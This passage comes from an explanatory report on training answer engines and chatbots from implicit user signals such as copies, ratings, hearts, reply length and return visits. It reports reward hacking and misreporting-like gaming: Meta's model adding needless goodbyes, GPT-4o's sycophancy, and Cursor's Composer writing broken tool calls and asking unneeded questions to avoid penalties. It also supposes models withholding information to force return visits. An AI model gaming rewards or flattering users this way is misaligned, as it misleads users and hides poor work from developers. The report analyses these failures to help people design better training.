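Other users keep an answer without copying it, by taking a screenshot or typing it out. Hutchison and colleagues' tool detected retyping by comparing what students typed with the suggestion on the screen. Of the 55 students, 34 typed out at least one suggestion instead of pressing Tab, and the more often students did this, the fewer planted errors they tended to accept. A log that counts only copy commands could therefore miss some of the more careful users.

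### How a model could increase copying

A model can get users to copy more often without making its answers more useful. It could put a museum's opening time in a box with a copy button, or split one set of computer commands into four boxes so that the user has to copy four times. Counting at most one copy per answer would remove the reward for splitting. An engine could measure the effect of the box by randomly choosing which users see the same words with it and which see them without it.

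These checks wouldn't stop a model from changing what it writes to get copied more often. Suppose someone asks whether their landlord can keep their deposit. A model rewarded for copying might draft a letter demanding the money back, because people copy letters more often than explanations. The user might copy and send it without learning that the landlord was entitled to keep the deposit.

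## Ratings, conversation length and return visits

When a user copies a sentence or corrects a price, the feedback applies to particular words. A thumbs-up usually applies to a whole answer, and a return visit may depend on the user's whole experience with the product. These broader signals can reflect qualities of an entire answer, such as completeness, but they give developers little help in finding the part that needs fixing.

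### Who gives ratings

Someone who presses thumbs-down is almost certainly unhappy about something, so ratings need less interpretation than scrolling or silence. But few users leave ratings. In Meta's AI chatbot, users can press and hold a message to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. According to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one.

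At that rate, an answer seen by 10,000 people gets about ten hearts, and an answer to a question only one person asks almost certainly gets none. Counting hearts can't show which of two such answers was better.

Meta's researchers found that hearts cluster in personal writing, recommendations and "AI bonding", and that people often send one as they say goodbye. Someone who looks up a museum's opening time may be just as satisfied but has little reason to send a heart. The rate of hearts, like rates of clicking and copying, therefore can't be compared fairly across topics.

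Thumbs buttons have a different bias. In the Bing Copilot data, users gave more of their praise with the buttons and more of their criticism in messages. The balance also depends on what the product asks for.

### How the feedback form affects the ratings

*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a study conducted with eBay, examined how 40 products with generative AI features collect feedback. Eight had no feedback tool. The others almost always asked for negative feedback but asked for positive feedback much less often or in less detail. Some phone versions accepted only complaints, although the web version also accepted praise, and others accepted no feedback. A product's ratings could therefore appear to get worse just because more of its users switched to phones.

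Many products also hide the buttons in a menu, or show them only when the user hovers over the answer or holds a finger on it. The researchers designed their own feedback tool and tested it with 13 eBay users, all of whom noticed thumbs icons below an answer. But people who don't scroll to the end of an answer never see buttons placed below it. If an answer is so long that readers give up halfway, its ratings will come mostly from those who finish it.

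Users also disagreed about what they were rating. Even when the screen showed a single piece of generated text, some thought the thumbs applied to that text and others to the whole feature. They disagreed even more when the screen showed generated text and recommended listings together. The same confusion could arise in an answer engine that puts one pair of thumbs below a text, a row of source cards and some images.

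A list of possible reasons can make a thumbs-down more specific, and most participants liked having one. But the 24 eBay employees who reviewed existing feedback tools found it hard to tell "irrelevant" from "inaccurate". In an answer engine, that distinction can help show whether an error came from finding the wrong pages or misinterpreting the right ones. In one version of the prototype, most users also didn't realise they could choose several reasons.

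Separate buttons for the sources and the text might help with credit assignment. Frik and colleagues cite an experiment in which feedback about particular modules of a system worked better than feedback about its overall output. But the eBay reviewers worried that several sets of buttons would confuse people and take more effort.

An engine that counts only thumbs-down ratings could miss some of its worst answers. When the researchers asked participants to imagine a harmful answer, some passed over the thumbs and looked for a way to report it or contact customer support, because they thought the thumbs were only for voting. The study had only 13 participants, who used a prototype, so it can't show how common this is.

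### Predicting Love reactions

Because hearts are so rare, Meta trained a reward model to predict which responses would receive one. Its researchers first checked whether hearts were related to retention, which they defined as a new user being active again 8 to 14 days after their first day.

When the share of a user's first-day messages that received hearts was ten percentage points higher, the user's odds of returning were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. All three figures control for how much the user had used the chatbot that day.

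These relationships are weak. If half of new users return, an 8% increase in the odds raises that share from 50% to 51.9%. A ten-point increase is also very large for a reaction that only 0.1% of messages receive. The relationships may not be causal either, since people who enjoy talking to a chatbot may be more likely both to send hearts and to come back.

The researchers trained the reward model on a million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the chatbot's response and a label for whether the user sent a heart. The researchers made sure that 10% of the examples had hearts, so that the model had plenty of positive cases to learn from. They labelled all the other responses 0, although most of those users had expressed no opinion.

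The researchers tested the model on ten versions of the chatbot, none of which they had trained directly to earn hearts. They compared each version's average predicted score on the same 10,000 prompts with the change in how often users gave hearts in an A/B test. The correlation was 0.95, though with only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.99. Even a correlation of 0.80 would help Meta reject an unpopular version before releasing it.

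The correlation is between averages over thousands of responses, so it doesn't show that the model can judge a single answer. It also shows only that the model predicts hearts. The researchers warn that using the model alone would give too much weight to a positive tone, and they recommend separate checks for factual accuracy, helpfulness and safety.

### What happened when Meta rewarded hearts

The researchers then used the predicted chance of a heart as a reward when training three versions of a Llama model, giving it a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three versions also had rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3), which came from models trained on the preferences of expert annotators. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

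| | No Love reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million prompts, approximately | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The larger weight raised the heart rate by 28%, which is only about 280 more hearts per million prompts, and lowered the average helpfulness score by 16%. The smaller weight did less damage, but its benefit is also less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from a 0.7% to an 18.7% increase.

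The model with the larger weight hacked the reward. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, so the model began to say goodbye for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time.

The goodbyes probably explain little of the gain. If the extra 2.1% of responses containing "bye" received hearts at twice the usual rate, the total would rise by only about 2%. A warmer tone may explain more. The retrained models wrote more cheerfully and used more exclamation marks, and the share of responses receiving hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. Some users may prefer that tone, so it is less clearly an error than a needless goodbye, but it doesn't make factual answers more accurate.

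The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely send a heart when a chatbot turns down their request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the safety reward to compensate. Safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions trained on hearts. An answer engine could face a similar problem when its sources don't settle a question, since a user who wanted a definite answer is unlikely to reward an uncertain one.

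As one remedy, the researchers suggest counting the Love reward only when the helpfulness score is high, but they did not test this. When training adds the rewards, a response can make up for being less helpful by attracting more hearts. A minimum helpfulness score would limit this.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more serious problem with ratings in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how an update to GPT-4o increased sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

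OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals. For this update, it added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this addition, combined with other changes, weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in how the signals are weighted can push the model towards flattery, even if each signal still scores the answers the same way. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the signal based on ratings gives them 5 and 9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. At 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8.

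The same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, so OpenAI's account doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed.

OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good before release, but none of those it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

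The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it measured some of the same things. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, preferences between two answers and usage patterns. If training teaches a model to earn thumbs-up by agreeing with people, the model will probably also do well in a test that counts thumbs-up. A test of whether the model corrects users' mistakes would have been more independent.

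The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, usage data and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if the A/B results were good.

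### Rewarding longer conversations

Developers who lack ratings can count replies instead, on the theory that people keep talking to a chatbot they like. Pang, Roller and colleagues tested this in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), using BlenderBot, an early social chatbot from Meta. They used 3.1 million of its messages to train classifiers that predicted how the user would respond. For each new message, the chatbot wrote 20 candidates, and the system chose the one with the highest predicted score.

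The researchers tried several definitions of a good response from the user. Crowd workers then compared the chosen messages with messages from the original chatbot, and the researchers used a language model to check the messages for unwanted behaviour.

| What the system tried to obtain | Comparisons won minus lost | Controversial | Unfriendly | Asked for information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
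| Any reply | −1.0% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| A reply of at least 20 words | +12.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| A joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5% | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

Choosing messages to get any reply made the chatbot more controversial and less friendly, and people didn't prefer the result. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have been provoking users into answering. Aiming for long replies produced messages that people preferred, but these were also more often unfriendly, and users can write long replies when they are angry.

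Requiring the user's reply to be joyful as well as fairly long halved the share of controversial messages. But a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects such as injustice, and a joyful reply is no evidence that what the chatbot said was true.

BlenderBot was far weaker than current models, and the system only chose among messages it might have written anyway. Reinforcement learning can change what a model writes, so it could push behaviour further in either direction.

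The researchers also tried to predict how many more messages or words the user would write in the conversation, but couldn't train a classifier that did this well. A person may stop because dinner is ready or the task is finished, and neither reason has much to do with the chatbot's last message.

Conversation length is even harder to interpret in an answer engine. A question about opening hours should take one answer, while planning a trip could reasonably take ten. Depending on the signal, training can also encourage a chatbot to end or prolong conversations regardless of what the user needs. Meta's models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without that reward, while the BlenderBot system asked for information more often when it was optimized to get replies.

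### Why Bing counts return visits

Search companies faced a similar problem with the number of queries. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which a bug made Microsoft's Bing show very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and the advertisements looked better beside bad results.

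Both numbers corresponded to important business goals, since Bing wanted a larger share of all searches and more revenue. If Microsoft had used them to judge experiments, it would have had a reason to make its search engine worse. To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the monthly number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

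The number of users can't show which version is better in an A/B test, because the experimenters decide how many users see each one. Queries per session is ambiguous, since a drop may mean that people found the answer sooner or that they gave up. That leaves sessions per user, which should rise if satisfied people come back more often. Bing made it a key measure for judging experiments.

Suppose each user normally makes 10 visits a month with 2 queries per visit, or 20 queries in total. After a change makes the engine worse, each user makes 9.5 visits but needs 2.4 queries per visit, or 22.8 in total. The number of queries rises by 14% even though quality has fallen, while Sessions per User correctly reflects the decline by falling 5%.

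Return visits are harder to inflate with bad answers than reading time or ratings, because the user has had time to find out whether the answer was good. Someone given the wrong opening time for a museum may press thumbs-up before discovering the mistake, but can still decide not to use the answer engine again.

Bad experiences can affect behaviour for a long time. In one Bing experiment that ran for 47 days, the difference in return visits between the two groups lasted about three weeks after the experiment ended. In another, a bug gave people a very bad experience, and their behaviour had not fully recovered after three months. These effects can distort the next experiment if it uses the same groups, so the researchers recommend randomly reassigning users before each experiment.

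### Why return visits rarely settle an experiment

According to *Online Evaluation for Effective Web Service Development* (2018), a good metric for an A/B test should move in the right direction when the service gets better or worse, and should be sensitive enough to detect the change. Sessions per User usually moves in the right direction but often isn't sensitive enough.

*Measuring Metrics* (Dmitriev and Wu, 2016) compared common search metrics on past Bing experiments. Panels of experts had labelled each experiment as good or bad for users, drawing on user studies and feedback as well as the existing metrics. A metric scored a point if it changed significantly in the direction that matched the label. Sessions per User had the lowest score of the metrics compared.

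Sessions per User could score low without often being wrong, because a metric that doesn't move earns no points either. Dmitriev and Wu explain that people need to search about equally often whichever engine they use, so extra visits to Bing mostly have to come from a competitor. Few changes are important enough to alter people's habits within a couple of weeks. The number of queries moved more readily, but usually in the opposite direction to quality, as it had with the bug.

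Running the experiment longer doesn't solve the problem. The uncertainty in the measured percentage change is roughly proportional to

(standard deviation / mean) / √(number of users)

For most metrics, collecting data for more days brings in more users and reduces the uncertainty. With Sessions per User, more days also widen the gap between people who visit often and people who came once, which increases the uncertainty. Over 31 days at Bing, the two effects nearly cancelled out.

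Suppose people average 12 sessions a month, with a standard deviation of 18. If each version has a million users, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.4 percentage points either side of the measured percentage change. The experiment can detect a change of about one extra visit per 20 people per month, but probably not a much smaller one. Microsoft would need four times as many users in each version to halve the interval, so a faster measure such as Session Success Rate is useful even though it depends on more assumptions.

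The click rate on web results was among the simple metrics that agreed best with the experts in Dmitriev and Wu's comparison. An answer engine can't rely on it, because a better answer may reduce clicks.

Return visits are even less suited to training on individual answers. If someone asks 40 questions in a week and then stops using the product, you can't tell from the log which answer drove them away, or whether any did. The Meta researchers also warn that retention is much harder to predict from a response than hearts are.

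### Baidu's mixture of metrics

Baidu measured return visits alongside several other signals when it tested an answer engine against its older web search. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports an A/B test on 1% of Baidu's search traffic. With the new system, the rate at which users changed their query fell by 1.45%, while page views rose by 1.04%, daily active users by 1.85% and dwell time by 0.52%. All four changes were statistically significant, and the researchers counted them as improvements.

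The rise in page views alone would be poor evidence, because Bing's bug had also raised page views. The fall in changed queries makes frustration a less likely explanation. The rise in daily active users is stronger evidence. If the test assigned people to the two versions in fixed proportions, more active users per day means the same people came back on more days.

Daily active users also rose more than page views did. If the two figures cover the same people and days, the average active user viewed about 0.8% fewer pages a day. This would fit a system that answered questions in fewer steps and that people used a little more often, in which case the extra page views came only from the extra visits.

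Baidu's paid annotators provide some independent support. They compared results without knowing which system had produced them and saw no overall difference for simple queries. For complex queries, the new system's wins outnumbered its losses by 13% of all comparisons. The live test changed the whole system at once, which may be why it affected return visits when most of Bing's smaller changes did not.

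The paper also describes a reward for training the model that writes Baidu's answers:

reward = (likes − dislikes) / (page views + clicks)

The text calls page views a positive sign, but they are in the reward's denominator, so an answer that gains views without gaining likes gets a lower reward. Rarely seen answers can also get extreme scores. If we ignore clicks and the smoothing that Baidu applies first, a single like from 10 views gives a reward of 0.1, ten times the 0.01 given for 10 likes from 1,000 views.

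### Returning out of need or dependence

Sessions per User can rise without any improvement in the answers. If an answer engine's plan for a trip to Padua leaves out hotels and the user comes back that evening to ask about them, the second visit counts as a new session, even though it is for the same trip. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks per user, but Bing had no good way to tell where one task ended and the next began. A model rewarded for return visits could learn to leave out information so that users have to come back for it.

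An answer engine could also gain visits by keeping people from becoming more self-reliant. If it gives someone train times without saying which website has the official ones, that person has to ask again next time, when they might otherwise have gone straight to the site.

The habit of returning to a chatbot can become harmful when people ask it personal questions. OpenAI listed emotional over-reliance among the safety concerns raised by the sycophantic update, and acknowledged that more people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Counting return visits doesn't distinguish a person who consults a chatbot before every decision from one who returns often because it is useful at work.

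Meta's results give some reason to expect trouble if developers train on retention. Hearts were associated with slightly higher retention, and rewarding them had the largest effects in emotional and social conversations. The researchers name retention as a possible future training target. None of these experiments measured dependence, so they can't show whether such training would increase it. Before using return visits as a reward, a company could ask a random sample of its most frequent users whether they wish they used the product less.

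## Training a model on what users do next

Developers can turn clicks, replies and edits into a training signal in several ways. They can label each answer good or bad based on the user's reaction. They can compare the answer with what the model would have written if it had known the user's reply. Or they can release a new version every few hours and reward it based on how users respond.

### Labelling answers from the next message

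*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) tested the labelling approach with a picture game. A person and a model saw the same ten abstract shapes. The person knew which three to five were targets and described them in writing, and the model selected or deselected shapes. The model won if it selected exactly the right set within 20 turns.

After each round of games, the model's original version read every move together with what the player wrote next. It labelled the move positive if the player approved or simply went on to the next shape, and negative if the player objected. The researchers then trained the playing model on the positive moves and gave the new version to more players.

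Over six rounds, the share of games won rose from 31% to 82%. The whole experiment, including several other training methods, took 7,230 games over four weeks and cost about $11,000. When the researchers brought back the untrained model for the last round, it won only 33% of its games, so players hadn't simply become better at giving instructions.

The model could label reactions accurately before it could play well, because phrases like "good" and "try again" each keep much the same meaning in any task. Fewer than one in ten of the moves it labelled positive had displeased the player.

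Chen and colleagues also tried making the negative moves less likely, but training on positive moves alone worked better. A negative label rules out one move without showing which of the many others was right.

This game suits the method better than a search does. The player knows the right shapes and sees every selection, whereas someone who asks when a museum opens doesn't know the answer. Players could also correct mistakes before the game ended. Even in the last round, only 53% of the model's moves exactly matched what a person would have done. The last move of each game got no label because the player wrote nothing after it. An answer engine would have the same problem with every user who asks one question and leaves.

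### Polite replies to failed attempts

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested the effects of continuing this kind of training for weeks. Small Qwen models attempted 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop, and each night they trained on the attempts that a judge accepted. When the judge used the shop's own score, the average test result rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there.

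Kongsilp then replaced that judge with a second small model, which read only the shopper's request and reaction. In one case, the assistant bought nothing, the simulated shopper thanked it for trying and left, and the new judge gave the attempt the top score. Three of five runs trained on one to three such failures on the first night. Their test scores fell to 3 or lower the next day and never recovered.

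A later version of the judge ignored any reaction that it didn't classify as a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, the share of give-ups and polite complaints that it classified as success fell from 15.8% to 1.0%. Four of five runs still scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, but by day 60 they had dropped to between 9 and 22. At most 10% of their training examples were failures, so mislabelling doesn't easily explain the drop. The stricter judge accepted about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 when the judge was given the true outcome. The runs may have dropped because they had too few examples, but Kongsilp did not test this.

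These models were unusually fragile because they trained on so few examples that one mistake could make up most of a night's training, and because they learned little besides how to complete a purchase. On a service with millions of users, one person thanking the assistant for a bad answer would have little effect. If users generally did this, more data wouldn't help, because the habit would affect a large sample as much as a small one.

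### Scoring each word with hindsight

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that a good-or-bad label contains at most one bit of information. A written comment can contain more, such as the location of the error or a suggested correction. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on the comment itself. Their method is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns to do without extra information what it can already do with it.

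A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. The method takes an answer that a user has replied to and calculates the probability of each of its tokens twice. The first time, the model sees only the conversation up to that point. The second time, its prompt also includes the user's reply, marked as a future message. The difference is the token's advantage, A:

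A = log p(token | context, reply) − log p(token | context)

Here the context is the earlier conversation and the part of the answer already written. Training makes tokens with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. This training needs no human labels or separate reward model.

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and requests only YES or NO. The model writes "YES, water is wet." and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." With that reply in its prompt, the model gives the extra words a much lower probability. If the probability of one token falls from 0.8 to 0.2, its advantage is ln 0.2 − ln 0.8, or about −1.39, so training makes the token less likely. If the probability of "YES" doesn't change, its advantage is zero and training doesn't adjust it. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer, including the part the user wanted.

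Unrelated follow-up messages have little effect. When a user asked for an email and then for the product of 27 and 4, the advantages of the email's tokens were all close to zero. The method therefore partly filters out follow-up messages that contain no feedback.

Kleine Buening and colleagues began with about 20,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback. About 6,000 consisted of one question and one answer, so there was no reply to learn from. The other 14,000 contained about 50,000 answers that users had replied to. The team trained four models on these answers and replies, and tested each model before and after training.

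| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard, maths and coding | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

The only clear decline was in maths and coding for Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, which also had the largest gain on AlpacaEval. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models interpret replies less reliably.

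AI judges score AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, and earlier experiments showed that such judges can prefer an answer with better style to one that corrects an error. IFEval avoids this weakness by using programs to check whether answers follow instructions, but the gains on IFEval were small. The largest was 1.3 points, or about seven more of its 541 prompts answered correctly.

The choice of conversations also mattered. When trained on 14,000 random WildChat conversations instead, Qwen3-8B gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval rather than 2.6, and its maths and coding score fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

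In an answer engine, this method can identify the words a user objected to but not the stage that caused the problem. Suppose a user says the conference dates in the Padua plan are last year's. The model may have copied them correctly from an outdated page. Lowering the probability of those dates would then teach the model to depart from its source, when the engine should have retrieved a newer page.

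### Learning from answers that another model wrote

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen and Olmo models on WildChat conversations, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers. This training is off-policy, meaning the data come from a different model or version than the one being trained. Off-policy data can contain complaints about mistakes the new model wouldn't make and leave out mistakes that it would make.

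Training a model only to imitate such answers can make it much worse. Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9 after this kind of training. Self-distillation did better because it can also make parts of a logged answer less likely.

Developers can try to correct off-policy data in much the same way as search engines correct clicks for position bias. They give each answer a weight:

weight = p(answer | model being trained) / p(answer | model that wrote it)

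An answer that the new model would write twice as often as the old one gets a weight of 2 in training. But the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences build up, and a few answers can dominate the training. If the new model makes every token in a 200-token answer 5% more likely, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If it makes every token 5% less likely, the weight is about 0.00004.

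Song and colleagues had a similar problem when they used a model's revised answers, written after feedback, to improve its first attempts. Leaving out the weights worked better than using them in full or capping them, and gave a biased but much more stable result.

Kleine Buening and colleagues couldn't calculate the weights, because the logs didn't include the probabilities that the OpenAI models gave each token. Chen and colleagues recorded the probability of every move and used it to limit the effect of negative examples. A company that wants to train on its own logs later would need to save these probabilities when the model writes each answer.

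### When one user's taste becomes everyone's default

Self-distillation can quickly adapt a model to a user's taste. In another experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues simulated a user who wanted short, casual answers suitable for beginners. After 50 replies from this user, the trained model beat its original version in more than 85% of comparisons, and after 200 replies in more than 95%. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 replies, the model soon adapted. The AI judge had instructions to ignore factual correctness, so the experiment measured only how well the model matched the user's style.

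This speed is useful for a personal assistant, but the default behavior of a model everyone shares may end up suiting whichever group complains more.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, try to separate faults from preferences. A language model splits each reply into parts and compares each part with the original request:

- a "Fix" is something that every fully correct answer would need
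- a "Spec" is an optional preference that fits the request
- a "Null" is unrelated, unclear or in conflict with the request

Suppose a user replies to the Padua plan: "The hotel costs 140 euros, not 104. I'd rather stay somewhere quiet. Can you also write a poem?" The price correction is a Fix, the preference for a quiet hotel is a Spec, and the request for a poem is a Null.

Qwen3-8B labelled 19.4% of the parts of feedback from real conversations as Fixes, 42.9% as Specs and 37.7% as Nulls. If those labels are roughly right, the Specs and Nulls, about four-fifths of the feedback, should not change the model's default behaviour.

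Li and colleagues use the Fixes to train the default model by self-distillation. They use the Specs to train a second component, which reads the question and the default answer and decides whether to suggest a change. They do not use the Nulls for training. In testing, the system changed fewer than 20% of the default answers.

This method raised the score of Ministral3-14B, another small model, from 49.8 to 53.2 on the MemoryBench benchmark. Sending Fixes and Specs through the same training process gave only 51.1, while self-distillation from whole replies gave 48.7, slightly worse than no training.

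MemoryBench uses simulated users, whose feedback is unusually clear. An AI annotator judged the first feedback fully usable in 97.0% of MemoryBench's training tasks, but in only 50.4% of tasks from real conversations. Results with simulated users, including those on personal style, may therefore overstate how well a method will work in a real product.

The sorting also doesn't establish whether a correction is true, so an answer engine would still have to check each Fix against a source.

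### How Cursor updates Composer every five hours

The company behind the Cursor code editor applies continuous training to Composer as well as Tab. Composer carries out whole coding tasks, which can involve reading files, running commands and editing code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a repeating cycle:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
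2. It converts users' responses into rewards.
3. It uses the rewards to adjust the model's weights.
4. It tests the new version and releases it if there are no significant declines.

The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data are on-policy. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it still helps.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the new version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often. If the second figure is a relative change, a rate of 20 dissatisfied messages per 100 tasks would fall to about 19.4. Cursor gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals. The new version was also 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the improvement. If the rewards were based on the same kinds of behaviour that the A/B test measured, the test was not an independent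 check. OpenAI's GPT-4o release had that weakness.

A single user's response is noisy, so this kind of training needs large batches. Suppose one method of handling a task gets a good response 51% of the time and another 50%. After 1,000 tries of each, the worse method would look better about a third of the time. After 100,000 tries of each, this would almost never happen.

Developers also have to decide how long to wait for feedback. Feedback on an edit Composer suggests usually arrives within an hour, but a fault in the code may take weeks to appear. Waiting longer would provide better evidence, but about an older version of the model. If someone asks for a museum's opening times on Monday and finds the museum closed on Saturday, a model on Cursor's schedule could have been updated about 24 times in between.

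Cursor expects this problem to grow as Composer takes on longer tasks and users check it less often. Each user response should then be more informative, because the user will be judging a finished result. But it will also cover far more work, which makes credit assignment harder. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* reports that one run can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, and introduces training with targeted written feedback to help assign credit.

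### How Composer exploited its reward

Composer twice found ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. It reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls, which are instructions in a fixed format. Cursor originally left examples with invalid tool calls out of the training data, so Composer learned to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose Composer earns 1 point for a success, loses 1 point for a failure, and has a 20% chance of success. Attempting the task has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while a broken call carries no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

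The second problem was that Composer began putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, even when the request was clear enough. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less often and changed the reward to stop the decline. It couldn't just penalise questions, because some requests are ambiguous.

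Training an answer engine only on answers that receive a reply could create the same kind of loophole. A bad answer would not be penalized if the user left without replying, so the model could benefit from discouraging replies when its answer was likely to be wrong. Including users who left without replying would fix this only if the engine could distinguish those who were satisfied from those who had given up.

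### Whether real users make hacking harder

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder for a model to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas people using it for real work will object if it fails them. Cursor can then use each attempted hack as a bug report to improve its training.

The two Composer cases support only part of this argument. Live use exposed faults in the reward, and Cursor could fix them. But users' reactions hadn't prevented either hack, because the reward left out the behaviour that mattered. Cursor credits its own monitoring with catching the drop in editing. Jackson and colleagues also say that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want, but that condition fails in a reward hack.

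Coding helps users expose bad work because they can run the program, they have to live with the result, and the editor records whether they keep the code. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues at Tencent (2026) rely on these conditions. They treat the code a developer ends up with as the right answer and train a completion model to produce it. They assume that developers will correct bad suggestions, since the outcome is their responsibility. The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

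A factual answer engine often meets none of these conditions. Readers may have no way to recognise a wrong date, may never act on it, or may discover the mistake somewhere the engine can't observe. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that the servers where companies train models typically can't access the places where people use those models.

Kongsilp tested what happens when users can't see the result. A small model acted as a customer service agent for an airline and a shop, and Gemini 3 Flash played the customers. The customers saw the conversation but not the company's database, so they couldn't tell whether the agent had made the right change. In one case, the agent failed to cancel a customer's flights, but the customer thanked it and left.

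The judge read such thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted for training were failures. After 30 days, the larger of two models completed 4% of its test tasks, down from 23%. Training on the true outcomes also lowered its score, to 13%, and with only three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The difference was clearer on airline tasks, where the model scored 35% after training on true outcomes and 2% after training on customers' reactions.

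These figures come from simulated customers and small models, so they don't predict what would happen to a large answer engine. But they show that interpreting users' reactions correctly isn't enough when users can't check the result.

### Consent to train on conversations

The main AI companies may train on many consumer conversations, but users can refuse. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. Opting out applies to new conversations, and OpenAI doesn't train on conversations in Temporary Chat.

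Anthropic may train on chats and coding sessions from consumer accounts if the user allows it, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, explains that this permission used to be off by default and is now on by default. Under its *Updates to our consumer terms*, Anthropic keeps the data for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. It won't use deleted conversations for future training.

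Google has separate settings for Gemini and Search. Its Gemini notice, which the monitoring site ConductAtlas quotes, allows training on chats while the Keep Activity setting is on. Google may also train generative AI models on a user's saved Search history, according to its *Find & manage Search Services History*. It first disconnects the data from the user's account. Users can turn off Search Services History if they don't want Google to save their searches (Euronews, 2026).

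Pressing a feedback button can override a user's earlier choice to opt out of training. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out rates an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Google's Gemini notice also makes an exception for users who send feedback after turning off Keep Activity. Data from people who have opted out will therefore come only from conversations in which they chose to give feedback, and will leave out the many in which they were mildly satisfied or gave up.

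Business customers are another gap in the training data. OpenAI doesn't train on their data by default, and Anthropic's consumer terms don't cover its Team and Enterprise plans. The training data may therefore largely leave out some of the people with the strongest reasons to check an answer, those whose work depends on it.

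## Training the retrieval step without click labels

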